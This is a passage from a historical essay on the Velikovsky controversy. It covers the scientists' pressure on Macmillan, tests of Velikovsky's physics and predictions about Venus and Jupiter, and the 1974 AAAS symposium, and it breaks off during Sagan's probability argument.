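Macmillan's president, George Brett (1950), took Shapley's warning seriously. On February 1 he thanked Shapley for "waving the red flag" and said he would get the opinions of three more scholars on the whole book. In *Notes on Worlds in Collision*, Thorndike (1950), the head of physics at Queens College, wrote that the physics was "not good" and that Velikovsky did not understand the problems his theory raised. He ranked the book low as scholarship but higher as a book to sell to general readers. C. W. van der Merwe, a physicist at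 New York University, thought the battle between the planets far-fetched, but he enjoyed the book and expected it to sell well. The third reader, a chemist, found no great flaws but thought astronomers might.

Macmillan went ahead, apparently on a vote of two to one. Contrary to what Shapley feared, the book had been through outside review, but the review was weak. Both physicists faulted the physics, none of the three readers was an astronomer, and the favorable opinions rested partly on the book's expected sales. Inside the firm, Skelley (1950), who read the proofs for Brett, reported finishing them "with at least as much belief as I can give to religion."

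### Attacks before publication

On February 25 *Science News Letter*, which Shapley headed, printed condemnations of the theory by an archaeologist, an orientalist, an anthropologist, a geologist and Shapley himself. None of them had seen the book. Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin, the colleague Shapley had mentioned, was the Harvard astronomer who had shown in the 1920s that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. Her critique appeared in *The Reporter* on March 14, after an earlier draft had been mailed to scientists, science editors and publishers. She argued that electromagnetic forces are unimportant in space, and that the events Velikovsky described could not have happened without them.

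She, too, had worked only from the magazine articles. Juergens adds that she combined phrases from three different pages of Larrabee's article into one sentence, put it in quotation marks and presented it as Velikovsky's assertions. When Larrabee complained that she had attacked a book she had not seen, she admitted it, but said she had since read the book and found it "better written... but just as wrong."

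Meanwhile Otto Struve, the director of the Yerkes Observatory and a former president of the American Astronomical Society, wrote to O'Neill and Atwater and asked them to withdraw their support for the book. O'Neill said he had not changed his mind. Atwater replied that the book had great merit, although he did not accept every conclusion. In the last week of March the museum dismissed Atwater from both his posts and canceled the planetarium show based on the book, which he had already announced. The magazine *This Week* published his plea for an open mind on April 2, under job titles he no longer held. On the same day the *Herald Tribune* ran a review by Struve instead of the one it had planned by O'Neill.

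*Worlds in Collision* went on sale on April 3. Scientists reviewed it in newspapers across the country, nearly always with contempt. The Caltech physicist H. P. Robertson called its scientific pretensions "too ludicrous to merit serious rebuttal." The book led the best-seller lists for weeks.

### The move to Doubleday

About 70 percent of Macmillan's sales came from textbooks, Gordin told Point of Inquiry, and the people angriest about the book were the ones the firm depended on for those sales. On May 25 Brett called Velikovsky to his office. According to Juergens, Brett said that professors at certain large universities were refusing to see Macmillan's salesmen and that scientists were writing to demand that the firm stop publishing the book. He showed Velikovsky a letter from Dean McLaughlin, an astronomer at the University of Michigan, who called the book nothing but lies and wrote that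 he had not read it and never would.

Brett begged Velikovsky to let Doubleday take over the book. Doubleday had no textbook department, so a boycott by professors could do it little harm. Velikovsky agreed on June 8. Ten days later the *New York Times* quoted an unnamed publishing official, who said that a flood of protests had hit Macmillan in "its vulnerable underbelly," the textbook division.

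Macmillan had negotiated the transfer without telling Putnam, who had worked there for 25 years and had brought in its best-selling book. The firm dismissed him as soon as the deal was done. It had his friend H. S. Latham, the editor-in-chief, tell him. Latham wrote to Velikovsky in 1963 that he still regretted the surrender. In December 1950 Skelley, who had believed so strongly in the proofs, told a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that Macmillan had "voluntarily transferred" its rights. The word "voluntarily" is misleading if Brett really pleaded with Velikovsky to save the firm from disaster.

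### Was there an organized boycott?

*Ideas in Collision* (2014), another review of Gordin's book, observes that how people tell this part of the story depends largely on what they think of Velikovsky's ideas. The participants also disagreed about it. After a columnist named Shapley as the organizer, he told *Newsweek*, "I didn't make any threats and I don't know anyone who did."

Two other astronomers willingly took credit. Paul Herget, the director of the Cincinnati Observatory, wrote to the columnist George Sokolsky that he had been "a very vigorous participant" in the campaign against Macmillan and did not believe Shapley was its leader. McLaughlin wrote to Fulton Oursler, the author of the *Reader's Digest* article, that the book had changed hands because of pressure from scientists and scholars. Juergens quotes both letters, but Herget's only partly supports his case, since it confirms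 that there was a campaign but contradicts the popular story that Shapley led it.

Shapley's private letters make his public denial look evasive. On March 8 he told Ted Thackrey of the New York newspaper *The Daily Compass* that a vice-president of the American Astronomical Society had wanted its council to protest to Macmillan. Shapley said he had opposed this because it would only give Velikovsky more publicity, and added that "Freedom to publish is a basic freedom." He also claimed that his only "hot communication" on the subject had been an earlier letter to Thackrey, and did not mention that he had written to Macmillan twice.

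Thackrey (1950) had heard about those letters from Atwater, and on April 10 he asked Shapley for copies and whether his reaction had influenced the museum's decision about Atwater. Shapley answered on June 6, two days before Velikovsky signed the book over. He enclosed the letters, which he found himself "sad, but not savage" on rereading, and denied that he was leading a crusade. He did not answer the question about Atwater. No letter links him to that dismissal, and the museum had its own reasons to reassure astronomers, since it had been about to present the theory to the public under its own name.

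The clearest case of a scientist withdrawing his business came after Macmillan had given in. On June 30 Fred Whipple, another Harvard astronomer, told the Blakiston Company, which Doubleday owned, that he would give the royalties from his book on the planets to charity and would not revise it again while Doubleday controlled the company.

The letters and admissions therefore show that individual scientists pressured Macmillan, and that at least two of them saw themselves as part of a common effort. The evidence that professors turned salesmen away is weaker. It comes from what Brett told Velikovsky, whose consent he needed for the transfer, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger. An organized boycott, with a leader and an agreed plan, is an inference. The Velikovsky Archive's *The Macmillan Co. & Related Correspondence* lists only two letters from Shapley to the firm and none from the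 professors who complained.

Later writers have often gone further. Wasserman's *Harvard Crimson* article *Some Should Not Be Heard* (1977) says that Shapley threatened to end Harvard's dealings with Macmillan's textbook division, but neither of his letters to the firm contains this threat. The Nation says that he "purportedly" threatened a boycott. Turney (2012), reviewing Gordin's *The Pseudoscience Wars* under the same title, writes of "suggestions" that one might follow. Gordin said in the interview that scientists threatened to boycott the firm, and Linda Hall Library agrees that some did, though not many. These accounts support Juergens on the main point, that Macmillan gave up the book because it feared for its textbooks. They do not require a conspiracy, because professors choose textbooks one course at a time, and a publisher could lose a good deal of business even if those professors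 had never consulted one another.

### Arguments for and against the pressure

The scientists' best argument was that the book gave professors reason to doubt Macmillan's textbooks. The firm was the leading American publisher of science textbooks, and its spring 1950 catalog listed *Worlds in Collision* under "Science." Professors who assign a textbook cannot check every statement in it and have to trust that the publisher did. If Macmillan's editors could not tell that Velikovsky's physics was impossible, they might have missed errors in the textbooks too. Shapley gave Thackrey this reason in March and said nobody feared that astronomers would be misled. The catalog listing also contradicted Putnam's assurance to Shapley in January that the book was not a scientific publication. The scientists could also say that they had silenced nobody, since customers may take their business elsewhere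 and the book stayed on sale.

This is a good argument for moving the book to another page of the catalog but a poor one for making Macmillan drop it, which the letter writers demanded if Brett described them accurately. A rule that textbook publishers may not sell books most specialists reject would also have stopped Macmillan from selling a book arguing for Bretz's flood in 1950. Concern about a label also doesn't explain why Struve wrote to Atwater and O'Neill, who had nothing to do with the catalog.

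It also looks bad that people who accused Macmillan of careless refereeing had not read the book, but they did not need all 401 pages to reject its central claim. Larrabee had reported the book's claims that the Earth stopped turning and that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky had explained the theory to Shapley in person and, in 1946, had sent many scientists a pamphlet called *Cosmos Without Gravitation*. Payne-Gaposchkin eventually read the book and published a longer critique in June, with the same verdict.

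Critics who had not read the book made mistakes about its evidence and its author's honesty. Payne-Gaposchkin and Struve argued that Babylonian observations of Venus from before the Exodus refuted the theory, but Velikovsky had given no date for the birth of Venus, and he thought the erratic movements in those records supported him. Waldemar Kaempffert of the *New York Times* accused him of suppressing the Babylonian tablets, although the book discusses them and quotes five years of their observations. These mistakes gave Velikovsky's supporters some justified complaints, though they did not make his theory any more likely to be true. As late as June 1951, the editors of *Harper's* wrote of a "remarkable lack of explicit criticism of the book based on careful reading."

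The pressure also failed to limit the book's readership. Gordin said that Macmillan gave Doubleday a best seller for free, and that the scandal made more people curious about the controversy. Shapley had predicted that a formal protest would have much the same effect. By 1977, according to Wasserman, the book had sold more than half a million copies.

Einstein treated Velikovsky differently than most of his colleagues did. In July 1950 he was tired enough of Velikovsky to ask him to stop sending his work. But Velikovsky moved to Princeton in 1952, and from late 1953 until Einstein's death in April 1955 the two met regularly at Einstein's home. The Nation reports that Einstein rejected the basis of the theory and told a historian that its author was a bit crazy. He also thought Velikovsky was perhaps worth reading, and that other scholars had no business persecuting him.

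## Testing Velikovsky's physics and his predictions, 1950 to 1980

The physical case against Velikovsky's theory does not depend on how anyone treated him. His supporters complained about that treatment, but they also came to argue that he had predicted surprising discoveries about Venus and Jupiter. He was right on two important points.

### Moving Venus

An object has to travel at about 60 kilometers per second to escape from Jupiter. Venus has a mass of 4.9 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so ejecting it at that speed would take ½ × (4.9 × 10²⁴) × (60,000)², or about 9 × 10³³ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in roughly nine months. In a critique quoted on velikovsky.info, the astronomer Carl Sagan, Velikovsky's best-known critic in the 1970s, estimated the energy as equal to a full year of the Sun's output. Jupiter would take hundreds of millions of years to produce that much energy from its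 own heat.

A defender of Velikovsky, whose comments appear in The Skeptic's Dictionary, objected that Sagan had forgotten Jupiter's spin. The spin would reduce the energy needed to eject a body, because Jupiter's equator moves at nearly 13 kilometers per second and a body thrown out in the direction of rotation would start with that speed. The ejection would still take more energy than the Sun puts out in five months.

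In Velikovsky's theory, Venus would have left Jupiter on a long, narrow orbit. Its orbit today is almost circular, and its distance from the Sun varies by less than 2 percent. To reach this orbit, it would have had to lose about 2 × 10³³ joules, dozens of times the energy needed to vaporize the same mass of rock. In *Information on Velikovsky*, an online discussion that Anderson (1997) started, Leroy Ellenberger included this surplus energy in a list of reasons for rejecting *Worlds in Collision*. Ellenberger knew the theory well because he had been a senior editor of *Kronos*, a journal that promoted it. He added that close encounters tilt orbits, yet Venus and Mars circle the Sun within a few degrees of the Earth's plane.

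Velikovsky (1950) argued in a letter to *The Spectator* that conventional astronomers also had to explain how elongated orbits became round, because the planets had started out on such orbits under the tidal theory, then a well-known account of the solar system's origin. But that theory allowed billions of years for the change, while his own allowed a few thousand at most.

Loose objects would fly off the Earth only if it stopped turning suddenly, so some critics overstated the effects of a stop. Sagan calculated that the Earth could slow to a halt in less than a day without throwing off loose objects, though the heat would bring the oceans to a boil. Velikovsky's daughter, Shulamit Kogan, replied in Physics Today that *Worlds in Collision* has a section on boiling seas, but she did not explain how anyone had survived to describe them. Velikovsky had also not explained what set the Earth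 spinning again at about the same rate, which would take an external torque as strong as the one that had stopped it.

### Eclipses, ice and tree rings

In *More on Velikovsky* (Physics Today, 1981), David Morrison, an astronomer at the University of Hawaii, asked whether the near-collisions Velikovsky described had left any evidence. He thought that arguments about their likelihood, including Sagan's faulty calculation of the odds against so many of them, missed the point. The near-collisions should have caused widespread eruptions, a break in the growth of trees, flooded coasts, and new craters and freshly melted rock on the Moon, all dating from the time of the events. Morrison said there was no sign of any of these.

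Kogan answered that Velikovsky had filled a book, *Earth in Upheaval* (1955), with such evidence. Her main example was a set of old shorelines about six meters above the present sea level. The geologist Reginald Daly had described them on coasts around the world and dated them to 3,000 or 4,000 years ago. But Velikovsky had written of tides miles high, and a modest fall in sea level is poor evidence for those. Ellenberger also noted that the native plants and animals of islands such as Hawaii had survived continuously.

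Velikovsky said that an encounter with Mars in 687 BC had shortened the month from 36 days to about 29½. Robert Newton of Johns Hopkins University checked this against a Chinese chronicle that Velikovsky had used to date the encounter. The chronicle lists 34 solar eclipses between 720 and 481 BC, and 32 of them match eclipses that astronomers calculate from the Moon's present motion. Three of the eclipses came before the supposed encounter. Newton used one of these, from 709 BC, to calculate that the month could not have changed by more than about 15 seconds, far less than the 560,000 seconds Velikovsky's claim required.

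Lynn Rose, a supporter of Velikovsky at the State University of New York at Buffalo, objected that the chronicle does not say where observers saw the eclipse of 709 BC. This weakens Newton's limit of 15 seconds, but the eclipse records still count against the 36-day month. A solar eclipse can happen only at new moon, so even an eclipse seen from an unknown place fixes the date of a new moon. The dates before and after 687 BC fit the same cycle. Rose also suggested that later compilers had calculated the early eclipses instead of copying old observations. That is harder to rule out, but there is no good evidence that Chinese astronomers of the period could calculate solar eclipses so far back.

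Ellenberger found a similar problem with Velikovsky's 360-day year. Around 1200 BC the Chinese counted 548 days from a winter solstice to the second summer solstice after it. That interval is one and a half years, which is 547.9 days if a year has 365¼ days but only 540 if it has 360. The Moon's orbit is also still nearly circular, although a planet passing very close to the Earth should have made it much more elongated or pulled the Moon away.

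Evidence from Greenland ice changed Ellenberger's mind. Snow there builds up in yearly layers that researchers can count. In 1982, researchers published results from a core drilled at a site called Dye 3, where the layers could be counted back more than 7,000 years. Velikovsky had said that debris from Venus darkened the sky for forty years after the Exodus, which should have left a thick layer of dust in the ice. Ellenberger reported that 67,000 samples had been examined for tiny particles, and that the only visible dust layer dated from about AD 175.

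Rose replied that part of the core had cracked and that dirt might have sunk through the ice. Ellenberger said that the researchers had kept the cracked pieces together and could measure acidity by melting small samples, and that dirt in a glacier stays in place. Ellenberger had explained away earlier ice cores for five years but could not explain this one, and he resigned from *Kronos* in 1986.

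Tree rings are also evidence against the theory. At least one bristlecone pine still alive in California was already more than a thousand years old in 1500 BC. According to Ellenberger, Velikovsky claimed that the catastrophe killed every tree at that time. When Ellenberger raised this with him in 1978, Velikovsky answered, "So? They survived."

### The appeal to electromagnetic forces

In *Cosmos Without Gravitation* (1946), the pamphlet he had sent to many scientists, Velikovsky declared that gravitation was an electromagnetic phenomenon, and he listed facts that he thought Newton's theory could not explain. One was that clouds stay up even though they consist of water, which is 800 times as heavy as air. Cloud droplets do fall, but they are so small that they fall very slowly, and slight updrafts can hold them aloft. He also asked why nitrogen and oxygen do not separate by weight when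 the wind drops. They stay mixed because their molecules are always moving rapidly and the air is never still for long.

Velikovsky was more cautious in a February 1955 letter to Einstein, which appears in *The Four Plans of the Universe*. He compared four possible arrangements of the solar system. In one, electrically charged planets moved through the Sun's magnetic field, and he admitted that the enormous forces this required counted against it.

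Donald Menzel, a Harvard astronomer, calculated in 1952 that Velikovsky's theory required the Sun to have an electric potential of 10¹⁹ volts, which he considered impossible. Then in 1960 the Australian physicist V. A. Bailey, who had never heard of Velikovsky, proposed that the Sun had exactly that potential. Juergens recounts in *Aftermath to Exposure* that Bailey later found an arithmetical error in Menzel's argument. This was embarrassing for Menzel, but it did not make Bailey right. A Sun with such a charge would hold back particles of one sign and expel the others with enormous energy. Spacecraft instead found protons and electrons streaming away from the Sun together, and the protons typically carry only about a thousand electron volts each. Matter in space stays nearly neutral because any large surplus of charge quickly attracts the opposite charge.

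Artificial satellites were another difficulty, because they circle the Earth in many planes and in both directions, which they could not do if its magnetic field steered them. Rose conceded this, and wrote that Velikovsky had retreated in his later years to the view that gravity was not the only force at work and that electromagnetic forces mattered most when planets came close together. That view does not remove the energy problem, because energy is conserved under electromagnetic forces too, and the 2 × 10³³ joules Venus lost in slowing down would still have had to go somewhere.

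### The letter to *Science*

On December 21, 1962, *Science* published *On the Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus* (Bargmann and Motz, 1962), in which the Princeton physicist Valentin Bargmann and the Columbia astronomer Lloyd Motz asked scientists to give Velikovsky credit for two predictions. They wrote that he had expected radio noise from Jupiter and a very hot surface on Venus before anyone had detected either. They disagreed with his theories but urged scientists to re-examine his other conclusions objectively. They also mentioned a December 1956 memorandum in which he had suggested that the Earth's magnetic field extends as far as the Moon.

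Velikovsky then offered *Science* a paper with more examples of his successes, but Juergens says that the editor rejected it without reading it. Menzel called the original letter "uncalled for." In *Harper's* in December 1963, he attributed any seeming success to "pure chance" and dismissed the heat of Venus with the poor argument that even liquid air is hot compared with liquid helium. He also said that the Earth's magnetic field broke off within several Earth diameters, but satellites soon followed its tail at least as far as the Moon. Motz wrote to *Harper's* to repeat that he disagreed with Velikovsky but thought scientists should study his work. The American Philosophical Society argued for months over Velikovsky's new paper, "Venus, a Youthful Planet," and rejected it in January 1964.

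Velikovsky was broadly right about the reach of Earth's magnetic field, but the field itself was not a new idea. *The Distortions Continue* (Frazier, 1980) quotes the geophysicist William Kaula, who pointed out that Carl Størmer had calculated the paths of charged particles in the field before 1910, and that Sydney Chapman and Vincent Ferraro had modeled how gas from the Sun disturbs it in the 1920s and 1930s.

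### The heat of Venus

Velikovsky wrote in *Worlds in Collision* that "the core of the planet Venus must still be hot." He gave as reasons its violent birth, its passages close to the Sun and its encounters with the Earth. He did not give a temperature. Astronomers knew in 1950 that the cloud tops were about −25°C day and night, and most expected the ground to be not much warmer than the Earth's. As late as 1959, one astronomer estimated the ground temperature at 17.5°C.

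Rupert Wildt had argued in 1940 that the surface of Venus was much hotter than this. Astronomers had already found large amounts of carbon dioxide there, and the gas lets sunlight through but absorbs much of the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat. Radio astronomers began to measure the planet's microwaves in 1956 and found a temperature of roughly 300°C. In December 1962 the spacecraft Mariner 2 flew past and confirmed that the heat came from low in the atmosphere or from the ground. Later probes measured about 460°C at the surface.

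Velikovsky was right that Venus is hot when most astronomers were wrong, though Wildt was right ten years before him. But Velikovsky attributed the heat to the planet's interior, which is hard to reconcile with how little heat Venus loses to space. Ground at 460°C radiates about 16,500 watts per square meter, while the cloud tops radiate only about 200, so the atmosphere traps nearly all the heat that the ground gives off. The amount that escapes is close to what Venus absorbs from the Sun, so most of it is probably returning sunlight and little of it comes from inside the planet.

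Even a recent birth would not make Venus's surface very hot, because rock conducts heat badly. If Venus had been molten 3,500 years ago, it would by now have a solid crust hundreds of meters thick, and only a few watts per square meter would leak through. Supporters saw this difficulty, and George Talbott, writing in *Kronos*, assumed large-scale volcanism that kept bringing heat to the surface. He calculated that Venus could then have cooled from a glowing state to its present temperature in the time available. But that heat would also have to leave through the cloud tops, where it has not been observed.

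Kogan made a better argument in 1981. The Pioneer Venus probes had measured more energy rising through the lower atmosphere than entering it as sunlight, which suggested a source of heat underneath. John Moore, who had worked on the infrared absorption of carbon dioxide, answered her the next year in *What happened to Einstein's papers?*, a letters column in Physics Today. At high pressure, carbon dioxide absorbs at wavelengths it would otherwise let through. When Moore included this absorption in a model of the atmosphere, the energy reaching the clouds from below was about 220 watts per square meter, close to the sunlight absorbed, with no other source of heat. Kogan replied that Velikovsky's young Venus would also have a greenhouse effect. That is true, but if the greenhouse effect can keep an old planet hot, the heat is not evidence that the planet is young.

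Velikovsky also wrote, incorrectly, that Mars gives off more heat than it receives from the Sun, which should follow if planetary encounters leave planets hot. Other evidence did not support a young Venus either. In 1980 his publisher, Doubleday, advertised that the large amount of argon-36 in Venus's atmosphere had led scientists to think it was younger than the other planets. Frazier sent the advertisement to planetary scientists. One of them, Michael McElroy of Harvard, thought Venus might be younger than the Earth, but only by about one million years out of 4.5 billion. In the 1990s radar images from the Magellan spacecraft showed some 900 large craters on Venus, far more than a planet's surface could collect in 3,500 years.

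Supporters counted Venus's rotation as another success, since radar showed in the early 1960s that the planet turns slowly backward. Velikovsky had expected the rotation to be "anomalous," a prediction vague enough to fit almost any unusual rotation. A collision with a large body early in the planet's history could also have reversed its spin.

### Clouds of petroleum

The prediction about hydrocarbons was much more specific, and Velikovsky chose it as a crucial test. He wrote in 1946 that Venus should be "rich with petroleum gases and hydrocarbon dust." Two astronomers, Wildt and Mount Wilson Observatory director Walter Adams, told him that the planet's spectrum showed no hydrocarbons. Adams added that most petroleum molecules absorb light too far into the infrared for photographic plates to record, so the question was still open.

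Velikovsky's claim that the clouds of Venus contain hydrocarbons seemed for a while to be confirmed. In February 1963 Lewis Kaplan, one of the scientists on the Mariner 2 mission, concluded that the clouds must consist of heavy hydrocarbons. Velikovsky's supporters cited this for years, but Mariner 2 carried no instrument that could identify hydrocarbons. Kaplan had inferred them from the temperature of the clouds, because he needed a substance that would condense there. Menzel still thought that the clouds were ice crystals. By 1973 several researchers had shown that both men were wrong and that the clouds are droplets of sulfuric acid, at a concentration of about 75 percent.

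Pioneer Venus settled the question of hydrocarbons on Venus in 1978. Vance Oyama, who ran its gas chromatograph, told Frazier that the instrument could have detected methane, ethane and propane but found none, which meant less than one part per million in the lower atmosphere. Another instrument may have detected a trace of ethane. Doubleday nevertheless advertised that Velikovsky's prediction had come true, citing "methane (hydrocarbons)" on Venus. But Velikovsky had written of oil raining on Arabia and Egypt, not of trace amounts. Kaula added that these gases are abundant on Jupiter, and that he could hardly imagine how a planet that came from Jupiter would have lost them so completely.

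### Radio noise from Jupiter

Velikovsky's most successful guess was that Jupiter emits radio noise. He ended a lecture at Princeton on October 14, 1953 by saying that the planet was cold but its gases were in motion. "It appears probable to me that it sends out radio noises," he said, as the Sun and stars do, and he suggested that someone investigate. In June 1954 he asked Einstein to help arrange a search. In April 1955, Bernard Burke and Kenneth Franklin of the Carnegie Institution announced that they had accidentally detected strong radio bursts from Jupiter. They had recorded the bursts for weeks before realizing that the planet was the source.

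Doubleday's managing editor, Walter Bradbury, immediately wrote to them about the lecture. Their reply appears in "A Near Miss," a chapter of Velikovsky's recollections. They wrote that anyone who speculated so much was bound to have "an occasional near miss," and they declined to meet Velikovsky. They might have been more gracious, since they had not expected the signals and he had publicly suggested looking for them.

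But he had not said how strong the noise would be, at what wavelengths it would appear or what would cause it. Every object above absolute zero gives off some radio waves. Jupiter's are remarkable because they come from charged particles moving in a powerful magnetic field. Supporters could say that this suited Velikovsky's general picture of a solar system full of electrical activity. But the prediction had no connection with the ejection of Venus or its encounters with the Earth, so nothing in *Worlds in Collision* would have needed to change if Jupiter had turned out to be silent.

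### What a correct prediction is worth

A correct prediction supports a theory to the extent that the theory made the result likely and its rivals made it unlikely. In the language of probability, the odds in favor of a theory, after the result is known, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(result if the theory is true) ÷ P(result if a rival is true)

The heat of Venus was strong evidence against a mild Venus, but it did little to favor Velikovsky over Wildt, because both expected heat. Jupiter's radio noise surprised almost everyone, but the near-collisions did not make it any more likely, so it is hardly evidence for them. Velikovsky's theory required petroleum clouds on Venus, and other theories gave no strong reason to expect them, so finding them would have been impressive. Their absence counts heavily against him. The Alvarez team's later prediction about a rare metal in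 rocks around the world was also of this riskier kind.

Counting successes ignores these differences. A physicist's scorecard in *Immanuel Velikovsky* covers twelve predictions and gives Velikovsky 5 points and the astronomers 3.5. He gets a full point for Jupiter's radio noise and loses no more than a point for saying that the Moon's craters formed around 1450 BC, although they are billions of years old. The geophysicist Walter Elsasser, who had known Velikovsky personally, told Frazier that Velikovsky made many predictions, waited for results and then remembered only the ones that came true. Elsasser did not think Velikovsky meant to deceive anyone.

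The philosopher Hugo Meynell gave perhaps the best reply on Velikovsky's behalf. He argued that a single hypothesis, very improbable at first sight, could have failed in many ways and had apparently been confirmed in just as many, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss each success separately as luck or the result of some other cause. A long run of unlikely successes can support a theory even when no single one is decisive, but Meynell's argument depends on the theory having passed the tests it could have failed. Velikovsky's theory failed four such tests, on the hydrocarbons, the heat of Mars, the length of the month and the dust in the Greenland ice. Ellenberger, who had once defended Velikovsky in several magazines, wrote that no topic he investigated had turned out to be close to what Velikovsky had said it was.

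## The 1974 symposium and the scholars who studied the affair, 1963 to today

In a letter published in December 1962, Bargmann and Motz asked scientists only to credit Velikovsky with two predictions, but the letter helped reopen the dispute. In September 1963 the *American Behavioral Scientist*, a journal founded by the political scientist Alfred de Grazia, devoted an issue to how scientists had treated Velikovsky. Juergens's *Minds in Chaos* first appeared there. That December, *Harper's* published another round of argument, *The debate over Velikovsky*, edited by Larrabee (1963).

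Velikovsky also found a new audience on college campuses, though not every student admired him. In 1965 Kim Masters, a Princeton sophomore, disputed his claim that the mythical Oedipus was the pharaoh Akhnaton. Velikovsky responded in the student newspaper with a reply of about 2,000 words titled "Lesson For a Sophomore," as Masters recalled in a comment on Maynard's *The day Venus hit the Earth* (2016). By the 1970s, according to The Nation, students loved Velikovsky and most scientists loathed him. Student groups called Cosmos and Chronos took up his work, and in July 1971 the Texas chapter circulated a list of at least eight predictions that it thought lunar probes had confirmed. One supporter wrote to Physics Today in 1978 about giving many talks to engineering societies, Mensa and university physics departments.

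The main outlet for this enthusiasm was *Pensée*, a student magazine in Portland, Oregon. David Talbott published it and his brother Stephen edited it. Between May 1972 and the winter of 1974–75 they gave ten issues to a series called "Immanuel Velikovsky Reconsidered." Circulation was between 10,000 and 20,000, and reprints brought the first issue to 75,000 copies. *Pensée* printed some criticism, but Velikovsky helped edit the first issue. *Scientific American* refused its advertisements, though *Science* and *Physics Today* accepted them. The magazine was deep in debt by the time it planned to cover ideas that conflicted with Velikovsky's. He would not agree to this, and some of his supporters started *Kronos* instead.

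### The San Francisco symposium

In July 1972, Walter Orr Roberts, a former president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggested a symposium after reading the first issue of *Pensée*. According to velikovsky.info's *Velikovsky's Challenge to Science*, Sagan endorsed the idea, but both he and Roberts said they were too busy to organize it. The editors of *Pensée* then proposed a session called "Venus — A Youthful Planet?" The association rejected the proposal and held its own symposium, which the astronomers Donald Goldsmith, Owen Gingerich and Ivan King organized.

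The symposium took place in San Francisco on February 25, 1974. King opened by saying that none of the organizers believed Velikovsky was right, but that millions of people had read his books and a discussion would be a public service. Someone in the audience complained that this made it sound as if real scientists were about to set laymen straight. The sociologist Norman Storer, who had spoken first, answered that the panel was not rigged and that his own position was "determined, dogged neutrality." Rose's *Transcripts of the Morning and Evening Sessions of the A.A.A.S. Symposium* records these exchanges. Rose supported Velikovsky, and the bracketed notes in the transcript often favor him.

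Peter Huber, a statistician from Zurich who had learned cuneiform as a teenager, spoke about Babylonian records of Venus. One set of tablets gives the dates when Venus appeared and disappeared over 21 years, and most scholars assign it to the reign of King Ammizaduga. Venus repeats its appearances almost exactly every eight years, with a shift of four days in the lunar calendar, so Huber could check the records against its present motion. He also argued that the extra calendar months implied by the tablets matched those in contracts from the same reign. He concluded that Venus was already in its present orbit in the early second millennium BC. Historians still dispute when Ammizaduga reigned, but the four dates they most often propose all fall before 1500 BC, when Velikovsky's comet supposedly first approached the Earth.

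Velikovsky replied that the tablets were several centuries younger and recorded Venus when it moved differently. In one passage Venus disappears for more than nine months, though today it never disappears for much more than two. Huber considered such entries copying errors. Rose objected in a note that only four of the recorded extra months clearly fit Huber's scheme. Errors in the text make its exact date uncertain, but they can't easily explain why so many other entries fit the planet's present orbit. Those entries should not fit if Venus was then moving like a comet.

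Velikovsky won some points. He got Huber to agree that three ancient eclipses, which a Princeton astronomer had used against Velikovsky in *Harper's* in 1951, were poor evidence. He also asked whether Huber taught ancient history, and Huber had to say no, although the program listed him as a professor of the subject. But Huber had checked one of Velikovsky's sources in the original cuneiform. Velikovsky had relied on a translation in which Venus "joined" the great stars, as if it were a new planet. Huber explained that Akkadian has no superlative and that the phrase meant the greatest of the great stars.

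J. Derral Mulholland, a specialist in planetary motion at the University of Texas, called the planets' motions the fatal flaw in the theory. He also said that modern celestial mechanics allowed for electromagnetic effects. In a reply that the Velikovsky Archive preserves, Velikovsky called this a retreat "of unprecedented significance," because his critics in the 1950s had insisted that gravitation and inertia explained everything. The retreat was smaller than Velikovsky thought, because the example he gave at the symposium was a report that the length of the day had changed by milliseconds after a solar flare, and he needed a force that could stop the Earth's rotation or at least tilt its axis. Velikovsky also accused Mulholland of assuming that nothing had happened in the past, and Mulholland answered that he was using observations.

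Sagan presented about a third of a long manuscript, with ten objections to *Worlds in Collision*. Wasserman quotes his verdict: "Where Velikovsky is original he is very likely wrong." When Velikovsky told the audience that he knew of no prediction of his that had failed, Sagan said he knew of many. Velikovsky then asked whether there might be some hydrocarbons in Venus's lower atmosphere, and Sagan kept asking how much. Velikovsky insisted that the amount did not matter, but Sagan pointed out that the Earth's own air contains about one part per million of methane, so a trace on Venus would prove little.

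Velikovsky pointed out that Sagan had raised his estimate of the surface pressure on Venus from about four times the Earth's in 1961 to about fifty times in 1962. Sagan explained that astronomers had meanwhile learned that the atmosphere was mostly carbon dioxide rather than nitrogen, which changed the calculation, and said that science advances because people can change their minds.

Sagan's jokes were harder to defend. Velikovsky complained that Sagan had publicly accused him of predicting frogs in the clouds of Jupiter, whereas the book says that heat on Earth made ordinary frogs multiply. Sagan admitted that the book did not say frogs had fallen from the sky. He then asked why Velikovsky accepted some parts of Exodus and ignored others. In the Bible, manna does not appear on the Sabbath, and a double portion comes the day before, a pattern that comet debris would be unlikely to follow.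 Velikovsky answered that he used only what many peoples had reported and treated the rest as folklore, which let him discard whatever did not fit his theory.

The morning session ran so late that the last speaker, the engineer Irving Michelson, had to wait until the evening. Sagan had another commitment and left before then, which annoyed Velikovsky. Michelson found that the energy needed to turn the Earth over was close to the energy of a great magnetic storm. Mulholland, who took him to mean a solar flare, pointed out that less than a hundred-millionth of a flare's energy reaches the Earth.

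The Los Angeles *Times* reported a consensus that Velikovsky had come off "a poor second," while the Oakland *Tribune* thought he had given at least as much punishment as he received. David Morrison, who had not taken part, later wrote that many people saw the debate as the beginning of the end of Velikovsky's following. But Huber told Buja and Künsch (2008), in *A Conversation with Peter Huber*, that half the audience had been for Velikovsky and half against, and that neither side would accept any arguments. He thought Sagan was as much of a prima donna as Velikovsky. He called evidence "surprisingly irrelevant" and said opinions were "stronger." Velikovsky's supporters, he said, took what he considered errors in a corrupt manuscript as proof that Venus had behaved erratically.

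Huber was describing people who had come to hear Velikovsky, many of whom had already made up their minds. Others could be persuaded, though slowly, as Ellenberger was by evidence from the Greenland ice.

In 1977 Goldsmith edited a book from the symposium, *Scientists Confront Velikovsky*, which left out the papers by Velikovsky and Michelson. Kirkus Reviews called Sagan's contribution the capstone of the book. Rose complained that Sagan had spent nearly two years turning it into almost a new paper, and that Velikovsky then got 30 days to answer.

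### The odds of repeated encounters

Sagan's best-known argument in that paper was also one of his worst. He considered a body whose orbit stretched from near Jupiter to inside the orbit of Venus, and estimated that it would take at least 30 million years to hit the Earth. The chance of a hit in any thousand years was therefore 1 in 30,000. Velikovsky had described five or six encounters, so Sagan multiplied the chances together. For five encounters he got

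(1/30,000)⁵ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻²³

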